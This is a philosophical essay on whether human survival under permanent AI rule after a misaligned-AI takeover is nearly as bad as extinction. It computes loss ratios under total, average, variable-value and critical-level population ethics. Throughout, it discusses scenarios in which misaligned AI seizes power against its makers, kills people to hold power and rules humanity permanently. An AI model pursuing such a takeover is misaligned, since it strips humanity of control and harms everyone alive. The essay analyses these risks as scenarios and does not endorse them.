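# Is human survival under AI custody nearly as bad as extinction? Impersonal and person-affecting answers

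## The outcomes being ranked and the terms needed

An AI takeover is an event in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals differ from the ones their makers wanted them to have, gain effectively all power over the future against their makers' intentions. Takeover is distinct from human extinction, though people often discuss them as one subject. An AI with all the power might kill everyone, or it might leave some or all of humanity alive with no say in what happens next. How much that difference matters depends on a dispute in moral philosophy. Survivors on one planet make up very little of what was at stake if what counts is the total good in the whole future, but billions of lives depend on the difference if what counts is how things go for particular people.

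### Three outcomes

In a human-directed future (H), humans keep control of the long-term future. In custody (K), humans survive an AI takeover but permanently lack control over their future. In extinction (E), an AI takeover leaves no humans alive, but the AI continues.

Custody could take many forms, so it helps to consider one case. Some decades after an AI takeover, nobody on Earth goes hungry. People marry, follow football, work if they want to and bury their parents. But an AI makes all the important decisions, including how much energy people get, what they may build and whether anyone leaves the planet, and humans can never regain control of them. The AI uses the rest of the reachable universe for its own purposes.

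In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "incapacitation", where people lose the capacity to build a decent daily life, from "disenfranchisement", where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The people in the example are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. They are probably also dominated, in Bales's sense, since the AI holds illegitimate power over them even if it seldom uses it.

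Custody is permanent by definition. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) allow that a disempowered humanity could be numerous and materially prosperous, but they count the loss of influence as permanent only if humans also lose every realistic means of restoring it. By this standard, a society that hands most decisions to machines but could still take them back is not in custody.

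### How many people would survive a takeover

Comparing custody with extinction matters only if some AI takeovers leave survivors. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that it is implausible that every takeover would kill everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, he guessed that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction and would kill about 50% of people now alive in expectation. The 50% figure combines the 25% chance of extinction with his guess that about 35% of people would die in the other 75% of cases, which adds roughly 25 percentage points.

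Greenblatt argues that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, for instance by boiling the oceans. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that such a delay would lose the AI well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very faint motive could be enough for it to keep humans alive. The AI might care about humans slightly, or it might expect to trade with some other party that does, such as aliens it meets later.

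He thinks a faint motive of this kind is perhaps 85% likely to exist. It could still fail to save anyone if the AI is impatient, if several AIs are racing each other, or if the AI never attends to such a small priority. Taking this into account, he estimates about a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. Most of the remaining 10 percentage points come from two other causes that a faint motive does little to prevent: an AI that kills people to help it win or hold power, and an AI that actively wants humans dead or altered beyond recognition.

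Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the percentages are rough estimates. The 35% is an average over very different cases. He writes that deaths from the takeover itself "could be the majority of people and could also be almost no one". Some of his survivors live in a shelter on a ruined planet rather than on the pleasant Earth described above, although he thinks preserving the Earth would probably also take less than a billionth.

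Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that any weak preferences an AI had about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people would probably not be the best way to satisfy them. In the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* makes the case at more length. It compares such an AI to human conservationists, who like nature but would happily edit out the parasites. An AI that liked humans might edit them too. Or it might freeze the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or grant every wish, including spiteful ones. Several of these examples are forms of custody, so the objection bears on how good custody would be as well as how likely it is.

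A commenter under Greenblatt's post raised a different objection, which may be harder to answer. The commenter argued that getting an AI to care about humans in the right way, even slightly, would take so much success at alignment that there would probably have been no takeover, and put the chance of enough caring, from all sources including trade, at no more than 10 to 15%. Another commenter pointed out that a tiny fraction of the reachable universe is still a lot of galaxies. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on an AI that will give up a small fixed share of its resources, however much it could do with that share.

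John Clark Levin, writing on the forum LessWrong in 2026, doubted that an AI takeover would kill an intermediate share of humanity. He argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and then the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths rise very fast. He expects about 89% of people to die, given a takeover. Levin also puts "outright extinction" and the survival of a tiny fraction of humans in zoo-like conditions into a single category. That may be sensible for counting deaths, but it assumes part of the answer to whether custody is nearly as bad as extinction.

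The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic about survival. In May 2026 he commented on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He put the chance that the species continues past 2100, given human disempowerment, at over 50%, and "maybe" at 80% or more. His main reason is also that keeping humans alive would take few resources. All of current civilisation needs about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could get by on far less.

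The agreement between MacAskill's figure and Greenblatt's adds little evidence, because the two rest on mostly the same argument. They also cover different events. Greenblatt's is for a seizure of power, whereas MacAskill thinks most disempowerment would happen with people feeling "pretty fine" about it, in which case the desperate resistance Levin describes would never begin. The exchange supports only the modest conclusion that nobody has a strong argument for dismissing custody as too unlikely to consider, and on two of the estimates it is the usual result of a takeover.

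### Welfare, axiology and two families of views

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It can be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of someone in terrible, unending agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all. A life worth living has positive welfare.

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. An "outcome" here is a whole history of the universe, including everyone who is ever born in it. Greaves argues in *Population axiology* that any plausible moral theory needs an axiology, including theories with rights and prohibitions that limit what people may do to bring about the better outcome. Ranking custody against extinction requires an axiology, but the ranking alone doesn't settle what anyone should do.

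On an impersonal view, one outcome can be better than another without being better for any particular person. Holtug (2004), in *Person-affecting moralities*, summarizes the idea as "welfare is good, period". Welfare counts the same whether it comes from helping someone who already exists or from creating a new happy person. The best-known impersonal view is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives.

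On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Arrhenius (2009) examines a similar slogan in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* Someone who thinks that existing is good for the person who exists could accept the slogan and still add up welfare exactly as on the total view. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley identifies the second premise that usually comes with it: existing cannot be better for a person than never existing.

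A human-directed future would have included an enormous number of people living among the stars who never exist under custody. Given both premises, their absence is bad for nobody, because there is nobody for it to be bad for. The comparison therefore covers only the people who do exist and how each of their lives goes. They lose the rest of their lives in extinction, whereas under custody they lose control over their future and perhaps some improvements that a freer civilisation would have brought them.

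### The loss ratio

"Nearly as bad as extinction" needs a number if different views are to give comparable answers. The loss ratio, L, supplies one:

L = (value of H − value of K) / (value of H − value of E)

Say a theory gives the human-directed future a value of 100, custody 10 and extinction 0. Then L is 90/100, or 0.9, and custody loses nine tenths of what extinction would lose. If custody is worth 95, L falls to 0.05. A value near 1 means that custody is nearly as bad as extinction, and a value near 0 means that it is nearly harmless by comparison. (Custody so miserable that it is worse than death would push L above 1.)

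L is also the break-even chance of extinction for someone who ranks gambles by their expected value. At L = 0.9, certain custody is as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a human-directed future. Anyone who would much prefer certain custody to that gamble has an L well below 0.9.

L is a relative measure. The absolute gap between custody and extinction is the value of K minus the value of E, and it can support the opposite conclusion. In the two made-up cases below, value is the number of good human lives from now on, and whatever the AI does with the universe has no value.

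| Case | H | K | E | L | K minus E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's future is short in any case | 10 billion | 9 billion | 0 | 0.1 | 9 billion |
| Humanity could have spread to the stars | 1,000 trillion | 1 trillion | 0 | 0.999 | 1 trillion |

Measured by the ratio, custody is far closer to extinction in the second case, but the good that survives under custody is more than a hundred times larger there. It would therefore be a serious mistake to infer from "custody is nearly as bad as extinction" that saving the survivors hardly matters.

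Each measure is useful for a different decision. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to custody is worth 1 − L times as much as moving it from extinction to a human-directed future. In the second case, 1 − L is a thousandth, so someone choosing between making takeovers survivable and preventing them should almost always work on prevention. But moving that point from extinction to custody is still worth 10 billion good lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. This is the figure to use when the money would otherwise be spent on something unrelated to AI.

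Calculating L requires a theory that measures how much better one outcome is than another. If a theory only ranks H above K and K above E, L could be anything between 0 and 1. Greaves notes that philosophers usually assume that ratios of differences in well-being are meaningful for individuals, and L requires the same to be true for whole outcomes. She also describes theories on which two outcomes with different populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, so L is undefined on those theories.

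Where L exists, doubling every value a theory assigns, or adding 50 to all of them, leaves L unchanged because the change cancels out of the fraction. Doubling every value doubles the absolute gap, however. One can therefore compare the loss ratios of two rival theories directly, but comparing their absolute gaps requires an exchange rate between their units.

The weakness of L is its benchmark, the future under human control. Suppose custody still contains 1 trillion good lives and extinction still counts as zero, but free humans choose to stay on Earth and live 2 trillion good lives there. L drops from 0.999 to 0.5, although nothing about custody has changed. Human control can also go badly. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control, and if humans would have used their freedom badly enough to make H worse than K, L turns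 negative. Any claim that custody is nearly as bad as extinction therefore depends partly on how well humans would have done on their own.

L also determines how much the fatality estimates matter. If a takeover ends in extinction with probability *e* and otherwise in custody, its expected loss, as a share of the loss from certain extinction, is *e* + (1 − *e*)L. Greenblatt remarks that on typical worldviews it should make little difference to anyone's actions whether extinction is 10% or 90% likely given a takeover. The arithmetic supports this if L is 0.999, since the expected loss only rises from 0.9991 to 0.9999. If L is 0.1, it rises from 0.19 to 0.91. A takeover might be worth great efforts to prevent even at 0.19, but with L this low, learning that it would probably spare people's lives removes most of the expected loss.

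## Parfit's three outcomes and the total view

The argument that custody is nearly as bad as extinction goes back to a comparison in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war. He guessed that most people would instead see the greater difference between peace and the first war, which accounts for nearly all of the deaths.

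The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Parfit's reason in full in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilisation were a single day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. If a war killed everyone rather than 99% of people, the rest of that history would be lost too.

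This only works if the surviving 1% recover. David Thorstad's retelling of the example in *High risk, low reward* makes this assumption explicit, saying that recovery would take centuries, a very short time compared with a billion years. Bostrom also expects that survivors would eventually rebuild, even after a total collapse, and says that anyone who describes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery never comes. Some scenarios do include an explanation. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) lists among the outcomes about as bad as extinction a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. Catastrophes with the same number of deaths can therefore fall on either side of Parfit's larger gap, depending on whether the survivors' descendants rebuild civilisation.

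By definition, humanity never recovers from custody, and an AI takeover explains why better than a nuclear war does. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, point out that an AI in power could copy itself as easily as people copy software, would never age and could monitor every part of society. Its rule might last as long as civilisation does. Yet custody might also begin without a single death, so it helps to list the deaths and the lost future separately, for a world of eight billion people.

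| Outcome | Present deaths | Human future lost |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | None | None |
| War kills 99%, survivors recover | 7.92 billion | A few centuries of delay |
| War kills 99%, no recovery | 7.92 billion | Most of it |
| War kills everyone | 8 billion | All of it |
| Custody after a bloodless takeover | None | Nearly all, if free humans would have settled space |
| Extinction in a takeover | 8 billion | All of it |

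Custody is close to peace in how many people die, but close to the war that kills everyone in how much of the future is lost. A bloodier takeover would increase the deaths without changing the loss of the future much.

Parfit later described a case closer to custody than either war in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). Everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, and human history ends when they die. Nobody dies early. Parfit still thought that the absence of future people would probably make things very much worse, given what they could have achieved on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy. He evidently gave great weight to the second column even when the first was empty. People under custody may have descendants, however, and their number matters a great deal.

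Parfit's readers differ on what the lost future consists of. An article in The New York Review of Books describes it as an enormous reduction in possible human happiness. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* (2014), stresses Parfit's hope for progress in moral philosophy, which Parfit thought religious assumptions had held back. If unfinished moral philosophy is the main loss, people on a comfortable Earth under AI rule could still finish it without settling other galaxies, provided the AI didn't interfere. But if happiness is the main loss, the number of people matters, and one planet can hold only a small share of those who might have lived. The total view measures the loss in happiness, or more exactly in the sum of welfare.

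### The astronomical waste argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people the lost future might contain. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy and many of its neighbours, has roughly ten trillion (10^13) stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once. Every second of delay in settling the region therefore means losing more than ten trillion possible lives. If future people could be minds running on computers, the loss is about 10^29 lives per second.

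Bostrom concluded from this that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, safety matters far more than how soon people settle space. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nothing people do now is likely to delay settlement by more than years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

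The risks Bostrom describes include extinction and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Custody belongs in the second group, if we ignore any value in what the AI itself does in space.

Much depends on whether the AI's control is permanent. Suppose an AI rules for 10,000 years, after which humans regain control and find the stars still unused. By Bostrom's arithmetic, this delay is about as bad as adding a thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk. For a billion-year future, the loss ratio would be around 0.00001. On the total view the delay hardly matters, even though it is longer than recorded history and the people who lived through it might well call it a catastrophe.

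### Calculating L

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have already lived. We can leave them out when calculating L on the total view, because their welfare is the same in every outcome and cancels out. For a first calculation, let every future life of normal length be worth 1 and immediate extinction be worth 0.

Now suppose that the AI leaves humans the Earth and takes everything else. Bostrom's most cautious estimate in 2013 assumed that a billion people could live here sustainably for a billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of 100 years each. For the human-directed future, take his lower bound for biological humans in the reachable universe, which is 10^34 years of life, or 10^32 lives. Then:

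L = (10^32 − 10^16) / 10^32 = 1 − 10^−16

Written out, L is 0.9999999999999999. Someone who accepts the total view and ranks gambles by expected value should therefore be indifferent between certain custody, with a billion people living good lives for a billion years, and a gamble that gives one chance in ten thousand trillion of a human-directed future and extinction otherwise. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the total view, or to doubt expected value as a guide when probabilities are this small. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their own case for prioritising the far future may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

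The survivors' quality of life barely affects the ratio, so L is practically the same for a pleasant Earth as for a dreary zoo where life is barely worth living. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, describes custody in which people may live as well as fairly meagre resources allow but get only a tiny part of the cosmos. If they live twice as well as the calculation assumed, K rises to 2 × 10^16 and L falls by another 10^−16.

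The answer changes if free humans would also have stayed on Earth, because H is then 10^16 as well. If the same number of people live equally good lives under custody for just as long, L is 0. The loss of control adds nothing to L, because on the total view control matters only through its effects on welfare. If the AI instead kept 10 million people in a reserve for the same billion years, K would be 10^14 and L would be 0.99. For an Earth-bound humanity, L depends on how far the AI reduces human numbers or welfare below what free people would have had.

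On Newberry's population estimates, L rises quickly once free humans leave Earth. His highest estimate for biological humans on Earth is 10^16 lives, the same as Bostrom's, though he derives it differently, by assuming ten billion lives a century for 100 million years. In each row below, custody keeps 10^16 lives on Earth.

| Where free humans would have lived | Lives in H | L |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^16 | 0 |
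| Solar System | 10^27 | 1 − 10^−11 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 1 − 10^−20 |
| Milky Way, including digital people | 10^45 | 1 − 10^−29 |

### What would lower L

**A small reachable future.** Despite the jump between the first two rows, modest doubt about space settlement is not enough to make L low, because the largest scenario dominates an expected-value calculation even when it is unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 to the expected number of future lives. Likewise, with 10^16 lives under custody, the chance that free humans would fill the Solar System has to fall below about one in 100 billion before L drops below a half.

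Bostrom adds in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain it is that other civilisations won't already have settled large parts of it. This limit matters for the largest estimates of H but affects L much less, since the Solar System alone is enough to put L within a hundred-billionth of 1.

**A high risk of extinction after H.** Humans who keep control of their future can still destroy themselves. In Thorstad's simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That equals four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

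Thorstad uses the model to argue that high risk makes it less valuable to prevent catastrophes, but the model also applies to custody. An AI strong enough to rule the world could presumably prevent wars and engineered plagues. If it keeps the risk at 0.1% per century, and a century under custody is a tenth as good as a free one, custody is worth about 100 free centuries. If free humans would face a 20% risk every century, H is worth 4 and L is −24, so custody has a higher expected value than freedom.

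If free humans would instead face two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, H is worth about 641 and L is 0.84. So this objection to a high L holds only if the danger continues. Thorstad thinks the evidence that it will end is poor. Bostrom is more hopeful, partly because a disaster on one planet couldn't kill everyone once there were many self-sustaining colonies in space. The model also leaves out population growth, and enough growth would move L back towards 1.

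**Custody that shares resources.** If the AI gives humans a fraction *s* of the resources they would otherwise have had, and they use them equally well, L is 1 − *s*. For L to be 0.9, the AI would have to give humans a tenth of the reachable universe. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of those resources. If the AI gave up only that much, the survivors would be saved but L would still be almost 1.

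Custody is permanent by definition, but nobody living through a takeover could be sure that their situation was permanent. Greaves makes this point about a totalitarian takeover, which may look permanent but turn out to be short-lived. If survivors have a 1% chance of regaining a future worth as much as H, a takeover that spares them has an expected L of about 0.99 instead of 1 − 10^−16. That 1% chance is worth 10^30 lives in expectation, or 100 trillion times as much as a billion years of life on Earth under custody. On the total view, the main reason to want survivors may well be that they could escape.

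**A bad human future.** All of these figures assume that human-directed lives are good on the whole. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Parfit was cautious about this. In a later book, Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Some philosophers expect the suffering that humans cause to animals to outweigh the good, and the total view counts the animals. Slightly worse lives would make little difference, because H would still be far larger than K. But if the human future were bad overall, it would be worse than extinction, and an L near 1 would no longer mean that custody was a great loss.

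### The gap between custody and extinction in absolute terms

In absolute terms, the total view gives more weight to whether an AI spares anyone than presentism does, which counts only people alive at the time of choice. The total view can seem to give survival almost no weight, and less than presentism does, because its L is so close to 1.

On presentism, the loss from extinction is the remaining years of people now alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post, roughly estimates this loss from a population of 7.6 billion, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Each person loses about 32.5 years, which adds up to roughly 250 billion years of life. On the total view, the loss from extinction instead of custody on Earth is 10^18 years of life, about four million times as much. Even if presentism counted eight billion whole lives as lost, the total view's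 10^16 lives would be 1.25 million times as many. For the two losses to be equal, everyone alive today would have to live for 125 million years under custody.

The total view counts everyone presentism counts, as well as their descendants. If those descendants have good lives, the total view must favour custody over extinction by more than presentism does. This comparison assumes that saving an existing person is worth the same amount on both views, and someone unsure between the two views would have to defend that assumption.

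*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an EA Forum post about technological stagnation, uses 0.0000001% of humanity's potential as its example of a tiny share that is vast in absolute terms. If the full potential is 10^32 lives, that share, one billionth, is 10^23 lives. An AI that gave humans a billionth of the reachable universe would allow ten million times as many people to live as Earth could hold in a billion years.

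The 10^16 figure requires a billion years without extinction. Bostrom used it to argue that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, and Thorstad quotes that calculation in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, at the start of a series on inflated estimates. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give humanity only a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years and assume ten billion people live in each century, which still yields 10^14 expected lives. If custody had the same prospects, the total view's gap would still be over 10,000 times the present population.

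A constant risk of extinction cuts the number much further. With a billion people per century and a 0.1% risk each century, Thorstad's formula gives about a trillion future lives under custody, or 125 for each person now alive. At 20%, it gives only four billion. If the AI lets existing people live out their lives but allows no children, the two views agree exactly. The total view's larger gap therefore depends on custody lasting and including new generations, though it needn't last anywhere near a billion years.

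Some rough figures for spending show when each comparison matters. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so $1 billion saves 250,000 lives. They also suggest, as a deliberately low estimate, that $1 billion of well-targeted work on AI would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points or more in absolute terms; written as a probability, their figure is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Suppose the same money could instead turn extinction into Earth-bound custody with an equal probability. Using 10^32 lives for H and 10^16 for K, and ignoring any long-run effects of the nets, the expected gains are:

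| Use of $1 billion | Total view | Presentism |
|---|---|---|
| Shift 0.001% from extinction to H | 10^27 lives | 80,000 lives |
| Shift 0.001% from extinction to custody | 100 billion lives | Up to 80,000 lives |
| Mosquito nets | 250,000 lives | 250,000 lives |

The total view ranks preventing takeovers far above making them survivable, because of L, and ranks making them survivable far above bed nets, because of the absolute gap. Presentism ranks bed nets first, but only because the assumed shift in probability is as low as 0.001%. With a shift of 0.01%, either kind of work on AI could save up to 800,000 existing people in expectation.

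Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Custody and extinction both count as existential catastrophes, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A total utilitarian loses little by following it while a human-directed future is still possible, because turning certain extinction into certain custody is worth no more than a 10^−16 chance of H. Once nobody can prevent a takeover, L no longer matters to the decision, and maxipok gives no guidance on a choice that could be worth 10^16 lives.

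## Average, variable-value and critical-level views of a small surviving population

The total view treats custody as nearly as bad as extinction because it adds up the value of all lives, and free humans could have had vastly more lives. On some of the many impersonal views that don't simply add, custody loses half as much value as extinction, or only a quarter as much. On others, custody is worse than extinction even though every survivor has a life worth living.

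Most of these views began as attempts to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. The total view implies this because enough extra lives worth living can make up for any drop in quality. Suppose free humans would have had 10^30 lives at welfare 80, where lives above 0 are worth living, but an AI took over and bred 10^32 humans at welfare 1 instead. Total welfare would be higher, so the total view would rank this custody above human freedom (L would be −0.25). Many philosophers see results like this as a reason to look for another theory.

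Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, including those alive at the takeover, at an average lifetime welfare of 40. Extinction adds no lives. Custody adds 10^16 lives, at welfare 60 in a good version and 30 in a poor one. The human-directed future adds 10^30 lives at welfare 80. The example leaves out any minds the AI itself has and, for now, what people alive at the takeover would lose by dying early. On the total view, L is 1 − 7.5 × 10^−15 for the good version and even closer to 1 for the poor one.

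### The average view

The average view ranks outcomes by Q, the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because extra people can't make up for a lower average.

Extinction leaves the average at 40. The 10^16 lives under custody swamp the 100 billion past ones, so good custody brings the average to almost exactly 60, and the human-directed future brings it to 80:

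L = (80 − 60) / (80 − 40) = 0.5

The number of people matters only until it is large enough to outweigh past lives. With a trillion lives under custody, L is 0.55, and with 100 billion it is 0.75. Raising the human-directed future from 10^30 lives to 10^50 does not change L. L now depends almost entirely on the quality of life under custody, which hardly affected it on the total view. If welfare under custody were 75, L would be about 0.13.

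Poor custody lowers the average to 30, and L rises to 1.25. Extinction then ranks above custody, even though all 10^16 people have lives worth living and their existence harms nobody.

This result comes from the descendants, not the survivors. Suppose dying early would deprive each of eight billion existing people of 30 units of welfare. If the AI lets them live out their lives but allows no children, average welfare rises from 40 to 42.4. The average view therefore ranks childless custody above extinction, even though it ranks extinction above poor custody that lasts a billion years.

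### Variable-value views

The average view looks odd when few people have lived. If only ten people will ever exist, Greaves suggests, adding one more happy person arguably seems more worthwhile than if there are already 100 billion. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles on which population increases have more value when the population is small, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng later gave a fully specified version. The value of an outcome is

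V = Q × f(N)

where N is the number of people who ever live and f is a weight that rises with N but levels off towards a ceiling. While f is still climbing steeply, the view behaves like the total view. Once f is nearly flat, it behaves like the average view. The ceiling is what blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population at welfare 1 can never be worth more than 1 times the ceiling, however many people it contains.

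One such weight is f(N) = 1 − e^(−N/α). The parameter α sets how large the population must be before adding people raises f only slightly. f reaches 0.63 when N equals α and 0.99 when N is about 4.6α.

| α | L, good custody (60) | L, poor custody (30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2.35 trillion | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 10^16 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 10^20 | 0.9999 | 0.99996 |

With α at a billion, humanity is already large enough that its size no longer matters, and the results match the average view's. With α at 2.35 trillion, L falls to 0.26. Humanity is still small by this standard, so extinction after 100 billion lives gets a weight of only 0.04. Custody and the human-directed future both get full weight, since 10^16 and 10^30 lives are far more than α. Settling the stars therefore improves on custody only by giving people a better quality of life.

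This is the most favourable result for custody from any of these views in the example, and it depends on a value of α that is hard to defend. The figure of 2.35 trillion comes from Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*. They ask readers to imagine a vast, splendid future and then add one person whose life is excellent by present standards, such as a happy professor. Surely this addition doesn't make the whole of history worse. But the professor lowers the average, so a variable-value view is compatible with this judgement only if it still gives some weight to numbers at that population size. With 120 billion past lives and optimistic assumptions about the future, α has to be at least 2.35 trillion. The view then comes close to the total view in some respects. It ranks 1.3 trillion people at 1% of some high welfare level above ten billion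 people at the full level, whereas on the total view just over a trillion people at 1% would be enough.

A larger imagined future requires a larger α. If adding one person at welfare 60 must not worsen a history with 10^30 lives at welfare 80, α has to be at least 4 × 10^29, and L for good custody is then within 2 × 10^−14 of 1. So anyone who would welcome the professor even in that future has to give up the figure of 0.26. Spears and Stefánsson mention that a cap on how much any person's welfare can contribute to the value of an outcome would avoid this. But some enormous gains to people who are already well off would then count for nothing.

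### Critical levels and critical ranges

Critical-level views go back to adding, but charge an entry fee. Each life contributes its welfare minus a fixed critical level c, so the value of an outcome is

V = N × (Q − c)

The total view is the special case where c is 0. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, trace the critical-level view to Blackorby and Donaldson in 1984, who showed that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if c is positive. Adding lives barely above 0 then makes an outcome worse, however many are added.

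Let c be 50. Good custody adds 10 units per life, or 10^17 in all, while the human-directed future adds 3 × 10^31, so L is 1 − 3 × 10^−15, much as on the total view. Poor custody subtracts 20 units per life. This raises L only slightly, to less than a hundred-trillionth above 1, but it makes custody worse than extinction. Once nobody can prevent the takeover, then, on this view extinction is better than poor custody by 2 × 10^17 units. Existing people would lose 8 billion times 30 units by dying, which is nearly a million times smaller.

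Human control doesn't guarantee lives above the critical level either. Mogensen applies the view to a future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which copies of human minds run on computers and do most of the work. Many copies would exist for only minutes or hours, to finish a single task. Their whole lives would contain so little welfare that each would probably fall below any useful critical level. On this view, the human-directed future would then be a moral catastrophe, worse than extinction.

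It is hard to say where the critical level c should be. If it is low, Greaves notes, a large enough population of lives just above it is still better than any paradise, which is hardly less repugnant than the original Repugnant Conclusion. If it is high, the view implies that adding any of a great many good lives would make the world worse.

Critical-range views replace the single critical level with a range. Building on a suggestion by Parfit, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, characterised rankings that leave some populations of different sizes unranked. Adding a life above the range improves an outcome, adding one below the range worsens it, and adding one within the range produces an outcome incomparable with the original. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article on the utilitarian debate, calls lives within the range "meh".

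With a critical-level range from 0 to 70, both versions of custody are incomparable with extinction, and the human-directed future is better than all three. L has no single value, but calculating it at each critical level in the range gives results from 1 − 7.5 × 10^−15 to 1 + 10^−14 for good custody. The view therefore clearly supports preventing a takeover but gives no guidance on whether a takeover should leave survivors.

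Incomparability can also prevent an undisputed benefit from making survival better than extinction. Sparing eight billion existing people is plainly good for them, and if they had no children, a critical-range view would rank it above extinction. But if they have 10^16 descendants at welfare 60, the value of those descendants could be anything from +6 × 10^17 to −10^17, depending on the critical level. The benefit to existing people is far too small to settle the comparison, so the view no longer ranks the AI's sparing them above extinction.

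### The Sadistic Conclusion

Any view on which adding good lives can make an outcome worse has a further problem, which Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. Such a view implies that, starting from the same population, adding people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living.

Suppose an AI kills everyone alive and then breeds a billion people who spend their whole lives in torment, at welfare −100. Average welfare across history falls from 40 to 38.6. Poor custody, with its 10^16 good lives, would have lowered it to 30, so the average view ranks the torture of a billion people above those good lives. A critical level of 50 gives the same ranking, since the tortured lives subtract 1.5 × 10^11 units of value and the good ones subtract 2 × 10^17. The variable-value view with α at 2.35 trillion avoids this ranking as long as welfare under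 custody stays above about 1.6.

Bossert and colleagues prove that, given a mild technical condition, in a broad class that includes average, variable-value and critical-level views, every view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. A critical range can avoid both conclusions if it stretches from neutral lives up to clearly worthwhile ones. But, as *Population Ethics* points out, it then makes a paradise incomparable with an enormous population of lives barely worth living, whereas people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion presumably want to say that the paradise is better.

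### Past people and other animals

On the average view, the value of custody depends on how good the lives of people who died long ago were. If past lives averaged 65 instead of 40, good custody would have an L of 1.33 and would rank below extinction. The view therefore implies that new evidence about the happiness of ancient farmers could show that an AI should not have spared humanity, which is hard to believe.

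*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) states this thought as an axiom, "independence of the utilities of the dead", and derives critical-level views from it. Past lives cancel out on those views, as on the total view. So anyone who rejects the average view because of the ancient farmers has some reason to accept a view on which L is close to 1.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, reach a similar destination without asking anyone to give up the average view. They call the lives that a choice leaves unchanged the background population. If the background has Z members at average welfare z, adding n people at welfare w changes the average by

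n(w − z) / (Z + n)

When Z is much larger than n, the denominator is practically constant, so the change is proportional to n(w − z), which is the critical-level formula with z as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the rankings of the average view and variable-value views converge on those of the critical-level view as the background population grows.

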